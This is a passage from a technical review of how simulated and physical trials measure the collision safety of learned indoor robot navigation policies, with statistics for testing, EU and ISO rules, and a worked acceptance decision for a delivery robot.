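The table below gives these figures, with the newest studies first. Earlier sections described the 2026 studies, but three older ones are new here. *SAFER* (Srouji, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) trained and tested a collision-avoidance policy entirely on a physical robot. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022, a different team from the NavRL++ developers) compared several training methods in simulation and on a robot. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) ran nine policies in a real room and in a scanned copy of it.

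| Policy | Physical runs | Success, simulated | Success, physical | Collisions, simulated | Collisions, physical | Filter on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues, standard motion rule | 20 | 71% | 20% | 27% | 80% | None reported |
| Qian and colleagues, measured response | 20 | 81% | 100% | 9% | 0% | None reported |
| He and colleagues, VIA | 500 | 98% | At most 92% | 2% | 8% | None reported |
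| Chen and colleagues, SEA-Nav | 40 | 90% | At most 88% | 5% | 13% | On |
| Yoo and colleagues, three policies | 90 | – | 41% | – | 57% | Off |
| Yoo and colleagues, same policies | 90 | – | 69% | – | 21% | On |
| Srouji and colleagues, policy only | 60 | – | 70% | – | 18% | Emergency braking |
| Srouji and colleagues, full system | 60 | – | 92% | – | 2% | Emergency braking and search |
| Xu and colleagues, standard policy | 9 | 65% | 22% | – | – | None reported |
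| Xu and colleagues, policy with a collision limit | 9 | 74% | 67% | – | – | None reported |
| Kadian and colleagues, nine policies | 405 | Near 100% for eight of nine | Varied widely | – | – | Stop on contact |

A dash means that there is no comparable figure. SEA-Nav's simulated figures come from its most crowded rooms.

Some collision rates rose between simulation and the physical trials, while others fell. Qian and colleagues used a different robot in each setting, so their figures do not measure how a single policy's collision rate changed from simulation to the real world. The comparison between their two policies is more reliable, because both controlled the same robot in the same scenes. The policy that did better in simulation also did better on the physical robot, by a wider margin. Even so, zero collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

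VIA's higher collision rate on the robot is also hard to interpret, because the simulated rate comes from roughly one crash in 50 trips. A policy with a true collision rate of 8% would do at least that well in about one in 12 such tests, so luck in simulation could explain part of the rise. The study by He and colleagues also used different robots in simulation and in the physical trials.

SEA-Nav's collision rate rose from 5% in simulation to 13% on the physical robot. If its true physical rate had been 5%, the chance of five or more collisions in 40 runs would have been about 5%. The rise is probably real, but the physical test may have been harder because one of its four scenes included a pedestrian.

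Yoo and colleagues measured a collision rate of 57% with the filter off and 21% with it on. If they had published only the runs with the filter on, a reader might have taken 21% for the policies' own collision rate.

### Sliding along simulated walls

Kadian and colleagues avoided mismatched tests by copying a real room into the simulator. They placed tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 m room, scanned it with a 3D camera and imported the scan into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. They used three layouts with increasing numbers of boxes and set five routes in each.

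Their robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. At each step the policy could move it forward 25 cm, turn it 30 degrees left or right, or stop. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal. The researchers trained nine policies with a version of PPO, varying the camera input and the simulator settings. Each policy drove every route three times in the real room and three times in its simulated copy, for a total of 810 runs. The physical half took 40.5 hours.

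To measure how well the simulator predicted the physical results, they calculated what they call the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC). If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. It is close to 1 if the policies' scores on the robot rise in proportion to their scores in simulation, and close to 0 if the simulated scores do not help predict the physical ones.

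With settings close to those of a 2019 Habitat competition, the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) for success was only 0.18. Eight of the nine policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit it at an angle, instead of stopping. The policies had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts. The physical robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact, so the same command left it stuck against the wall.

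The researchers then looked for better test settings. They tried the simulator with and without sliding and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had no sliding and no random error:

| Measure | SRCC with competition settings | SRCC with the best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Success weighted by path length | 0.603 | 0.875 |

The second measure scores a successful run higher the closer its path is to the shortest one. By that measure, the competition settings put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order, and the best settings put 5.

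The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same nine policies to choose the settings and to calculate the final correlation. With so few policies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.844 is also wide, from about 0.4 to 0.97. But the explanation also has physical support, since a physical robot can't slide along a wall after its bump sensors have stopped it.

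Removing sliding made the simulator a better test, but it did not always produce better policies. A policy trained on colour images with sliding scored 0.61 on the robot for success weighted by path length. Two similar policies trained without sliding scored 0.33 and 0.44. Their training also included random movement errors, so sliding may not explain the difference.

A more serious limitation for collision avoidance is that the researchers stopped a run to protect the robot only after more than 40 collisions. A robot could therefore hit boxes many times and still count as successful. The SRCC of 0.844 shows that the corrected simulator predicted which policies would reach the goal, but it doesn't show that it predicted which would avoid collisions.

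A high correlation also doesn't mean that the collision rates match. Suppose three policies collide in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs and in 10%, 20% and 30% of physical ones. The correlation is 1, but the physical robot collides ten times as often as the simulated one.

*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) later applied the same measure outside navigation, to four tasks with robot arms and hands. Results on a general simulation benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with the physical results, so systems that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robots. In simulations built to match the physical set-up closely, the correlation was 0.895.

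### Safe-learning methods on a physical robot

Xu and colleagues asked whether methods that improve navigation in simulation also help on a physical robot. They trained policies with TD3 for a Jackal robot with a lidar, usually on 50 simulated obstacle courses, and tested them on 50 others. The standard policy used only the current scan. Other versions added a short memory, a Lagrangian limit on collisions, or a learned model of the robot's motion for planning. Another kept the standard design but trained on 250 courses.

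They then ran each system three times in each of three real places: a course like the simulated ones, a tight indoor space and a 30 m course. For comparison, they included the dynamic window approach, the classical planner described earlier.

| System | Simulated success | Similar course | Tight space | 30 m course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard policy, 50 courses | 65% | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
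| Standard policy, 250 courses | 74% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Memory of four scans | 68% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Collision limit | 74% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Planning with a learned model | 70% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Dynamic window approach | 82% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Some differences between policies were larger on the physical robot than in simulation. Training on 250 courses instead of 50 raised simulated success by only 9 percentage points, but physical successes rose from two of nine runs to all nine, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding memory raised simulated success by only 3 points, but the policy with memory succeeded in seven physical runs. Xu and colleagues suggest that memory matters more on a robot because the real world is less predictable than a simulator.

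Across the six systems, the correlation between success in simulation and success on physical robots is about 0.69. With so few systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, so the result is compatible with a strong relationship or none.

The physical trials provide only weak evidence for the collision limit. The policy with the limit succeeded in six runs and the standard policy in two, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers saw the policy with the limit back up and make small corrections in tight places, which the limit may have encouraged. But they counted only successes, so it is unknown whether the failed runs ended in collisions or timeouts.

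In simulation, their main measure of safety was survival time, the average length of a failed run, which ended in a collision or at the 80-second limit. It was 8.0 seconds for the standard policy, 16.2 with the collision limit and 55.7 for the policy that planned ahead. This measure favours slow or stationary robots. A robot that stood still until time ran out would get the best possible score, and one that crept into an obstacle would score higher than one that hit it quickly.

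### The BARN Challenge

The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge is an annual competition in which teams first compete in simulation, then run physical Jackal robots through courses built from cardboard boxes, with only a few centimetres of clearance around the robot. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022), the organisers' report on the first round, describes a simulated stage with five teams and a physical final with three, and concludes that the problem is far from solved. Later reports with the same title record ten teams in simulation and six invited to the final in 2023, and six in simulation and four invited in 2024.

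The latest two rounds allow a direct comparison of each team's results. Nine teams entered the simulated stage in 2025 and 17 in 2026, and four competed physically each year. In simulation, every team ran its software ten times on each of 50 unseen courses. A run with a collision or timeout scored zero. A successful run scored

shortest possible time / actual time

with a minimum of 0.125 and a maximum of 0.5. A robot therefore got the full 0.5 if it took no more than twice the shortest possible time.

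The average score also implies a minimum success rate. No run can score more than 0.5, so the 2026 winner, which averaged 0.4975, must have succeeded in at least 99.5% of its runs. The table shows these minimum rates alongside the physical results from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) for 2026 and from Xiao and colleagues for 2025. In the physical final, the organisers counted up to three successful trials per course, or nine in all.

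| Year | Team | Rank in simulation | Score in simulation | Lowest possible simulated success | Physical successes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | IN2BOT | 1 | 0.4975 | 99.5% | 7 of 9 |
| 2026 | EW-Glab | 2 | 0.4880 | 97.6% | 5 of 9 |
| 2026 | Team Robo | 6 | 0.4515 | 90.3% | 3 of 9 |
| 2026 | UFAM + INDT | 4 | 0.4814 | 96.3% | 0 of 9 |
| 2025 | RRSL | 7 | 0.3558 | 71.2% | 7 of 9 |
| 2025 | RobotiXX | 2 | 0.4873 | 97.5% | 3 of 9 |
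| 2025 | UVA AMR | 8 | 0.3475 | 69.5% | 1 of 9 |
| 2025 | EW-Glab | 3 | 0.4736 | 94.7% | 1 of 9 |

Simulation predicted the winner in 2026 but not in 2025, when the seventh-ranked team won the final by a wide margin. It predicted absolute performance poorly in both years. The 2026 finalists all succeeded in at least 90% of simulated runs, but only 24% of their physical attempts (17 of 72) succeeded. The results of the nine counted trials look better because they exclude many failures.

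Teams could adjust their software between attempts. Before doing so, each made one "cold" trial on every course, and only one of the 12 cold trials in 2026 succeeded. This is the more relevant figure for a robot that has to work in a new building without an engineer present.

The drop reflects more than the simulation-to-reality gap. The organisers made the 2026 physical courses longer and tighter than in earlier years. Interference from another event also kept EW-Glab from connecting to its robot for most of its session on the last course, where it had no successes. Under the more lenient 2025 rules, a robot could graze a box as long as the box did not move. The reports do not separate collisions from other failed trials.

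All eight finalists in the table used classical methods without machine learning. Their results show that software can lose much of its reliability on a physical robot even when none of it was trained in a simulator. Some of the loss in trials of learned policies probably has the same causes, such as noisy sensors or settings that suit only the simulated robot.

Few learned entries are on record. The team LiCS-KI won in 2024 with a network trained to imitate recorded driving. It returned in 2025 with a policy trained by reinforcement learning and ranked fourth in simulation, but its representative fell ill and the policy never ran in the final. No learned system took part in the last two finals, so they do not show that classical systems beat learned ones on a physical robot. In simulation, the learned baselines that the organisers supplied, including one from Xu and colleagues, ranked above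 the dynamic window approach.

Xiao and colleagues argue that classical systems suit these courses because they are robust, easy to debug and easy to adjust on site. Easy adjustment is a large advantage under the competition's rules. UVA AMR found that one of the most critical settings was how far its software enlarged each obstacle on the map. Too little enlargement caused collisions, and too much left the robot stuck. A team can change this setting between trials, while a learned policy usually has no equivalent and would need more training.

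### Training without a simulator

A policy trained on the physical robot has no simulation-to-reality gap, so its collisions must have other causes. One example is SAFER, a system that Srouji and colleagues developed at Apple. It corrects the commands of a human driver or another program rather than navigating to a goal by itself. It uses a lidar and ultrasonic sensors, which can detect glass.

At each step, SAFER predicts the robot's path. If an obstacle is within the stopping distance, SAFER brakes as hard as possible. If an obstacle is farther away but within twice that distance, the policy proposes a different velocity. SAFER then compares 25 velocities close to the proposal and picks the one with the best combination of speed, clearance and closeness to the driver's command. This took 20 milliseconds, while an ordinary dynamic window search of 2,500 velocities took 100.

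The researchers trained the policy with SAC in a real office. People drove the robot along set routes and sometimes tried to crash it. The emergency brake prevented most crashes. Each time it came on, the policy lost reward, so the policy could learn from near misses.

In the main test, a simple program made the robot drive forward at full throttle and weave from side to side in a part of the office it had not seen in training. The robot made 30 runs at a partly closed doorway and 30 towards a person walking straight at it.

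| System | Doorway successes | Doorway collisions | Person successes | Person collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking only | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Braking and ordinary search | 23 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| Braking and policy | 19 | 5 | 23 | 6 |
| Braking, policy and focused search (SAFER) | 27 | 0 | 28 | 1 |

The policy without the search had 11 collisions in 60 runs, even though it had trained on the same robot and sensors in the same office. Training without a simulator therefore did not by itself make the policy safe. The focused search reduced the total to one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The ordinary search had five collisions, not enough more than one to show that SAFER was safer than a classical planner with the same brake.

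Braking alone did not prevent collisions either. There were 12 in 60 runs, nine of them with the approaching person. A stopped robot can still be in someone's way. The robot may also have braked too late, because SAFER's predictions treat every obstacle as stationary.

The researchers also had an experienced driver follow set routes for an hour with each system. There were 14 collisions without protection, four with braking alone, three with the policy, two with the ordinary search and one with SAFER. These counts are small, but the systems rank in the same order as in the main test.

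### How far simulated rankings can be trusted

The evidence supports using simulation to find large differences between policies. The policy that Qian and colleagues trained on the measured response did better both in simulation and on the physical robot, and the corrected Habitat simulator ranked 31 of 36 pairs of policies correctly. Small differences in simulation are much less reliable. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, the policy with a collision limit and the one trained on 250 courses had the same simulated success rate, but the one with the collision limit failed in three of nine physical runs and the other in none.

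Rankings are also likely to fail if some policies exploit an error in the simulator. A policy that has learned to slide along walls looks better than a careful one in simulation, but not on a robot. Testing in a second simulator can expose such a policy only if that simulator handles contact differently. Kadian and colleagues found sliding enabled by default in several other simulators.

The physical trials in the table show no consistent ratio between collision rates in simulation and on physical robots. Some rates rose several times over, and one fell to zero. A company that needs fewer than one collision in 1,000 trips can't use a simulator to confirm that a robot meets that rate, even if the simulator ranks policies correctly.

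### Demonstrations without counts

Some studies measure collisions in simulation but describe the physical trials only with videos or drawings of the robot's path. For example, Wang and colleagues' study of learning from recorded failures shows the path that each method took in each physical scene. Their method reached its goals in all four scenes, three with a Turtlebot and one with a Go2.

That outcome is likely even if the policy still collides fairly often. It crashed in 10.9% of simulated trips. If the physical rate were the same and each scene were a single trip, it would complete all four without a collision about 63% of the time.

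The collisions of all three other methods in the Go2 scene are harder to explain. In the hardest simulated room, these methods had crashed in 27%, 31% and 32% of trips. At those rates, all three would crash in a given scene only about 3% of the time if their runs were independent. Either the Go2 scene was much harder than any of the simulated rooms, or the researchers chose a scene or runs in which the difference was clear, but the published paths are not enough to tell which.

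Choosing which run to show can make a policy look much safer than it is, even without any dishonesty. Suppose a policy collides in 30% of its runs and a team films it until it records a run without a collision. The team has a 70% chance of getting one on the first attempt and a 97% chance within three attempts. The video would look the same as one from a policy that never collides.

The NavRL++ demonstrations, the Turtlebot tests of verified policies and the physical trials of the collision budget each have too few counted runs to estimate a collision rate.

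Researchers can also hide failures by leaving out a whole policy. If Tai and colleagues had reported only the policy that worked in the office, transfer from simulation would have looked completely successful in their study.

A competition makes this kind of omission harder because the organisers publish every team's simulated ranking. In 2026, an independent entrant called KKato ranked third in simulation with a score of 0.4856, which implies a success rate of at least 97%. KKato travelled to the final in Vienna but could not get the software to work on the physical Jackals and withdrew before making a run.

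## Testing a policy and deciding whether it is safe enough

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 physical trials. Thirty trips without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of more than 9%, so a company that wants to run a robot among people needs many more. A sensible order of testing is:

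1. Define what counts as a collision and how to decide who caused it.
2. Describe the conditions in which the robot will work.
3. Run thousands of simulated trips in those conditions.
4. Search the simulator for situations that make the policy fail.
5. Drive the physical robot slowly among soft obstacles.
6. Raise the speed and add people, clutter and new areas, one change at a time.

If the engineers retrain the policy after a failure, they should start again at step 3, because further training can introduce new faults.

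### Defining a collision and who caused it

The simplest definition of a collision is any contact between the robot's body and a person or object. Testers should also record whether the robot was moving, because a collision in which a person walks into a stationary robot may call for a warning light instead of a better policy.

When both parties in a collision were moving, it is harder to decide which was at fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) used a set of driving rules called responsibility-sensitive safety, which specify when a vehicle must brake and how hard. A learning algorithm controlled a simulated pedestrian and was trained to cause collisions with a car. Adding the rules to the algorithm's reward directed its search towards collisions in which the car had responded improperly.

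Whether a robot is to blame for a collision depends on the response time that the rules allow. That experiment set it to zero because the simulated car had no delay. Suppose a person steps out 0.3 m ahead of a delivery robot moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s². With no delay, the robot could stop in 0.25 m, so it would be to blame for a collision. With a delay of 0.14 s, it would need 0.39 m and could not stop in time. But it may still be at fault for passing a blind doorway at 1 m/s, so the rules should cover both its speed before the person appeared and its braking afterwards.

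### Describing the operating conditions

A collision rate applies only to the conditions of the test. For an indoor robot, these include its top speed and load, the floor, the narrowest doorway, the lighting, any glass or stairs, and how many people are around and how fast they move.

*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes a robot designed on the assumption that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 m/s. The robot began to brake when it observed a faster obstacle within a set radius. There were no collisions when the radius was large enough and the obstacles kept to the speed limit, but collisions occurred when either condition was not met. People walk at more than 1 m/s, so the assumption would not hold in an office corridor.

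### Choosing the measures

Success rate counts a crash and a harmless timeout as the same failure. Two robots can each succeed in 95% of trips even though one collides in 1% of trips and the other in 4%, with timeouts making up the rest of their failures. A change can also increase both successes and collisions, as adding subgoals did in simulated tests by Gu and colleagues.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
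|---|---|---|
| Collisions per run | The risk of one trip | Short trips make a robot look safer |
| Collisions per kilometre | The risk for a given amount of driving | Empty corridors add distance but little risk |
| Impact speed | How serious a collision could be | It leaves out the robot's weight and shape |
| Minimum clearance | How close the robot came to an obstacle | An average hides the few closest passes |
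| Near misses | Danger that did not end in contact | The count depends on the chosen threshold |
| Interventions | How often a person or safety device had to act | A cautious tester may stop harmless runs |
| Timeouts | How often the robot got stuck | The count depends on the time limit |

Collisions per trip and collisions per kilometre can rank robots differently. A robot that collides once in 100 trips of 10 m has one collision per kilometre. Another that collides twice in 100 trips of 100 m has a higher rate per trip but only 0.2 collisions per kilometre.

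Impact speed matters because a robot's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. A 40 kg robot carries 20 joules at 1 m/s but only 1.8 joules at 0.3 m/s.

Near misses give testers more data than collisions do. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a simulated data set of 600 runs in which the robot was in a near miss at 3.93% of time steps and in a collision at 0.06%. The study's main simulation produced no collisions, so it could not be used to measure how well the method predicted them. But near misses predict only collisions with the same causes. For example, a robot that can't detect a glass door may drive into it without a near miss first.

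### How many runs are enough

If a robot has a true collision rate of p per run and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
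| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same shortcut works for distance. If a robot drives 15 km without a collision, the upper bound on its collision rate is about 3/15, or 0.2 collisions per kilometre.

Distinguishing a 2% collision rate from a 1% rate takes far more runs than most studies include. Suppose a company wants to show that its robot collides in fewer than 2% of runs. It could plan 1,000 runs and accept the robot if it collides in at most 12. A robot with a true collision rate of 2% would pass this test only about 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would pass about 79% of the time.

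Comparing two policies is even harder, because both collision rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 2,300 runs of each policy. With only 300 runs each, the worse policy will have the same number of collisions as the better one, or fewer, in about one in five comparisons.

### Seeds, scenes and repeats

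These calculations assume that every run is an independent sample of the conditions the robot will meet. Suppose the 300 runs are ten repeats in each of 30 scenes. If the scene alone determines whether the robot crashes, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Real cases lie in between. With m repeats per scene and a correlation of ρ between repeats, n runs are worth about

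n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the bound is about 5%. A company that can afford 300 runs should therefore use as many different scenes as possible. Repeats are still useful after a collision, because they show whether the robot always fails in that scene or only sometimes.

A training seed is the starting number for the random choices made during training, so different seeds produce different networks. Testing several networks shows how reliably a training method works, but a company usually installs only one of them. Suppose one network in ten collides in 10% of runs and the other nine never collide. The average collision rate is 1%, but a company that installs the bad network gets a robot that collides in 10% of runs. Researchers who recommend a training method should test many networks, and a company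 should use most of its test runs on the network it will install.

### Searching for failures

Random trials waste most of their runs on easy situations. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warns that random testing can miss failures entirely. An adversarial search instead adjusts the scenario to make the robot fail, for example by moving obstacles or changing how people walk. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) extended one such tool, Surrealist, from drones to four-legged robots as part of an industrial workflow.

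A search for failures can produce implausible scenarios, such as a pedestrian who jumps sideways into the robot. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) says the central challenge for these methods is to balance exposing failures with keeping scenarios plausible.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) addressed this by searching for the most likely path to a failure. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. Reinforcement learning can do this by using each logarithm as a reward. For example, suppose a simulated pedestrian's sideways movements follow a normal distribution. Three movements of one standard deviation are about 20 times as likely as one movement of three standard deviations and two of zero. If both paths lead to a collision,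 the first has the higher total reward.

Lee tested the method on a prototype system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. A variant searches for failures that occur in one system but not another, so a company could use it to compare a retrained policy with the old one. The method depends on a realistic model of how people move, because otherwise the "most likely" failure may be rare in practice.

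A search finds failures but does not by itself show how common they are. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* therefore over-samples dangerous situations and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a person steps out of a doorway in one trip out of 1,000, and the robot hits them 20% of the time. In 1,000 random runs, testers would expect only 0.2 such collisions. If they put the person in half the runs, they would expect 100. Each collision then counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, which gives an estimated rate of 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02%. The estimate is correct only if the testers know how often the situation really occurs.

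The same study used data from weaker versions of the policy, which fail more often, to learn which situations are dangerous. In simulated driving and humanoid control, its methods estimated failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days. They could still miss a type of failure that the weaker versions did not have.

### Combining simulated and physical runs

Badithela and colleagues developed SureSim to combine a few physical trials with many simulated ones. The testers choose a large set of situations at random, simulate all of them and run a random subset on the physical robot too. The estimate is

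average simulated result + average of (physical result − simulated result) in the paired runs

Suppose a robot collides in 20 of 1,000 simulated layouts, or 2%. The testers build 60 of these layouts, and the robot collides in four of them, compared with one of the same 60 in simulation. The correction is 3/60, or 5 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 2% to 7%. The physical runs alone give 6.7%, but including the simulated runs reduces the uncertainty if the simulator is good enough.

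The simulator has to predict which individual runs will fail. If physical and simulated results vary equally, the differences between them vary less than the physical results only when the correlation between the two is above 0.5. Below that, the simulator adds more noise than it removes. Kadian and colleagues measured a different correlation, between average simulated and physical scores across policies. A simulator can rank policies correctly without predicting the layouts in which a particular policy will crash.

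Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up objects, not on navigation. With 60 paired tests, 700 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.72, it reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval for the arm's average score from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved more than 25% of the physical tests. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it saved more than 20%. It saved none when the correlation was about −0.05.

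The guarantee assumes that all the situations are drawn at random from the conditions the robot will face. The experiments met this assumption only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the physical ones. In navigation, testers would violate the assumption by testing only layouts that are easy to set up. They also can't include scenarios from an adversarial search without correcting for how often each one occurs.

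### Soft obstacles before people

The first physical trials should use foam blocks or empty cardboard boxes as obstacles, and a foam figure on a small cart in place of a moving person. A speed of 0.3 m/s keeps collision energy low and gives the tester time to press the emergency stop.

Low speed also hides some faults, because a delay in braking matters less. The tester should therefore raise the speed in steps and repeat the same courses at each step. Once the robot runs reliably at full speed among soft obstacles, the tester can add furniture, then briefed volunteers, then ordinary traffic. Changing only one thing at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a collision.

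### Standards and law in late 2026

Two standards matter most for indoor robots. ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023), known as ISO 3691-4, covers driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots in factories and warehouses. According to the summary in ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*, the brakes must stop the truck within the range at which it detects people. They must also engage automatically if the truck loses control of its speed or steering, and the truck must stop if it exceeds its rated speed. The standard includes tests of the truck's ability to detect people and requirements for preparing the area where it works.

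ISO 3691-4 does not cover the additional hazards of public zones, which are open to people without specific training or instruction, and refers readers to ISO 13482 for these. The current edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014, and as of June 2026 its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. The draft covers service robots in personal and commercial use, including physical contact between robots and people. A delivery robot in a closed warehouse would therefore fall under ISO 3691-4, while one in a hotel lobby would need ISO 13482.

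The European Union's 2006 Machinery Directive still applies in early December 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. Under the new rules, autonomous mobile machinery must work in an enclosed, protected zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Its control system must not take it beyond its defined task and area. Machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories is exempt.

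Where relevant, a human supervisor must also be able to monitor the machine remotely, stop it and receive alerts about dangerous situations. Useful alerts are hard to produce. In the 2026 study on predicting navigation failures, the most sensitive predictor detected 98.4% of the samples linked to collisions but raised a false alarm in 79.9% of the harmless ones. A less sensitive version detected 96.6% of the collision samples and raised false alarms in 41.3% of the harmless ones.

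The regulation treats machine learning separately if it performs a safety function, which means serving as a protective measure against a risk. Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning are in Part A of Annex I. Products in Part A always need an outside assessment, according to a UK government explanation in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). Conventional devices for detecting people are in Part B, and manufacturers can assess these themselves if they follow a suitable harmonised standard. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether a network that no longer learns after installation belongs in Part A.

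The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changes how AI rules apply to machinery but keeps the January 2027 date. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. AI that only automates a task or improves performance does not perform a safety function. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives an autonomous anti-collision device as an example of AI that does affect safety. Under the UK explanation, AI can also count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the stricter rules just by calling its policy a navigation feature.

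### Why certifiers rely on a separate safety function

A certifier usually asks whether the robot would stay safe if the policy gave the worst possible command. The certifier can concentrate on the robot's safety-rated scanner and brakes if they can stop it whatever the policy commands.

A protective field is much easier to check than a learned policy. A tester can place a target the size of a leg at the edge of the field, drive the robot towards it at full speed and measure where the robot stops. No comparable test covers a policy, and formal verification is so far practical mainly for small networks and stationary obstacles.

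Driving tests would take too long to show that a policy is safe enough. If a certifier requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million hours of driving without a failure, or more than 340 years for one robot running day and night. The maker of a scanner can instead analyse how each part fails and design the scanner to stop the robot when it detects a fault.

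A separate function also lets the company retrain the policy without certifying the scanner and brakes again, as long as the robot's speed, weight and braking stay the same. The policy still matters because the scanner has blind spots.

### A worked decision for an indoor delivery robot

Suppose a company wants to run a 40 kg delivery robot in an office building open to visitors. It will make 100 trips a day, averaging 40 m, at up to 1 m/s. The floors are level, barriers block the stairs and the glass doors have markings that the laser can detect. A safety-rated scanner can stop the robot independently of the policy.

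In 10,000 simulated trips, the robot collides 40 times. A search for failures shows that most collisions involve people stepping out of side doors into corridors. The engineers limit the robot to 0.5 m/s wherever walls are close on both sides, and collisions fall to 15 in 10,000.

Before the physical test, the company decides it must show that the robot hits objects on fewer than 1% of trips. It could make 300 trips and allow no collisions, or make 630 and allow two. A robot with a true collision rate of 1% would pass either test only about 5% of the time. But a robot with a true rate of 0.2% would pass the shorter test 55% of the time and the longer one 87% of the time. The company chooses 630 trips, each with a different start and goal, spread over several days. At about six minutes per run, the pace of Kadian and colleagues' trials, this takes 63 hours.

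| Measure | Limit set in advance | Result | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts with people | None in the test | 0 in 400 encounters | 0.75% of encounters |
| Collisions with objects | Upper bound below 1% of trips | 1 in 630, with a chair at 0.3 m/s | 0.75% of trips |
| Timeouts | Upper bound below 5% of trips | 18 in 630 | 4.2% of trips |
| Trips with a stop by the scanner | Upper bound below 5% of trips | 13 in 630 | 3.3% of trips |

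The robot passes every limit, but the first row is weak evidence that it is safe around people. The test can't rule out a contact rate of 0.75% per encounter. At 100 trips a day, with about 63 encounters with people, that rate would mean about one contact every two days. Evidence that the robot is safe around people therefore has to come from separate tests of the scanner and brakes at every speed the robot uses.

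At the rate in the test, the scanner would have to stop the robot about twice a day. If each stop prevented a collision and the scanner failed once in 1,000 such cases, the robot would collide with something about every 16 months. The engineers should therefore review each stop and correct the policy where they can, instead of relying on the scanner to catch the same mistake repeatedly.

If the scanner and brakes pass their tests and the robot meets legal requirements, the company can reasonably accept it for this building, at these speeds and with the scanner on. A different building or a retrained policy would need new trials. During the first 2,000 trips, the company should suspend the service if the robot injures anyone or hits an object for a ninth time. A robot with a true collision rate of 0.2% would reach nine collisions in those trips only about 2% of the time, while one with a rate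 of 1% would almost certainly reach nine.
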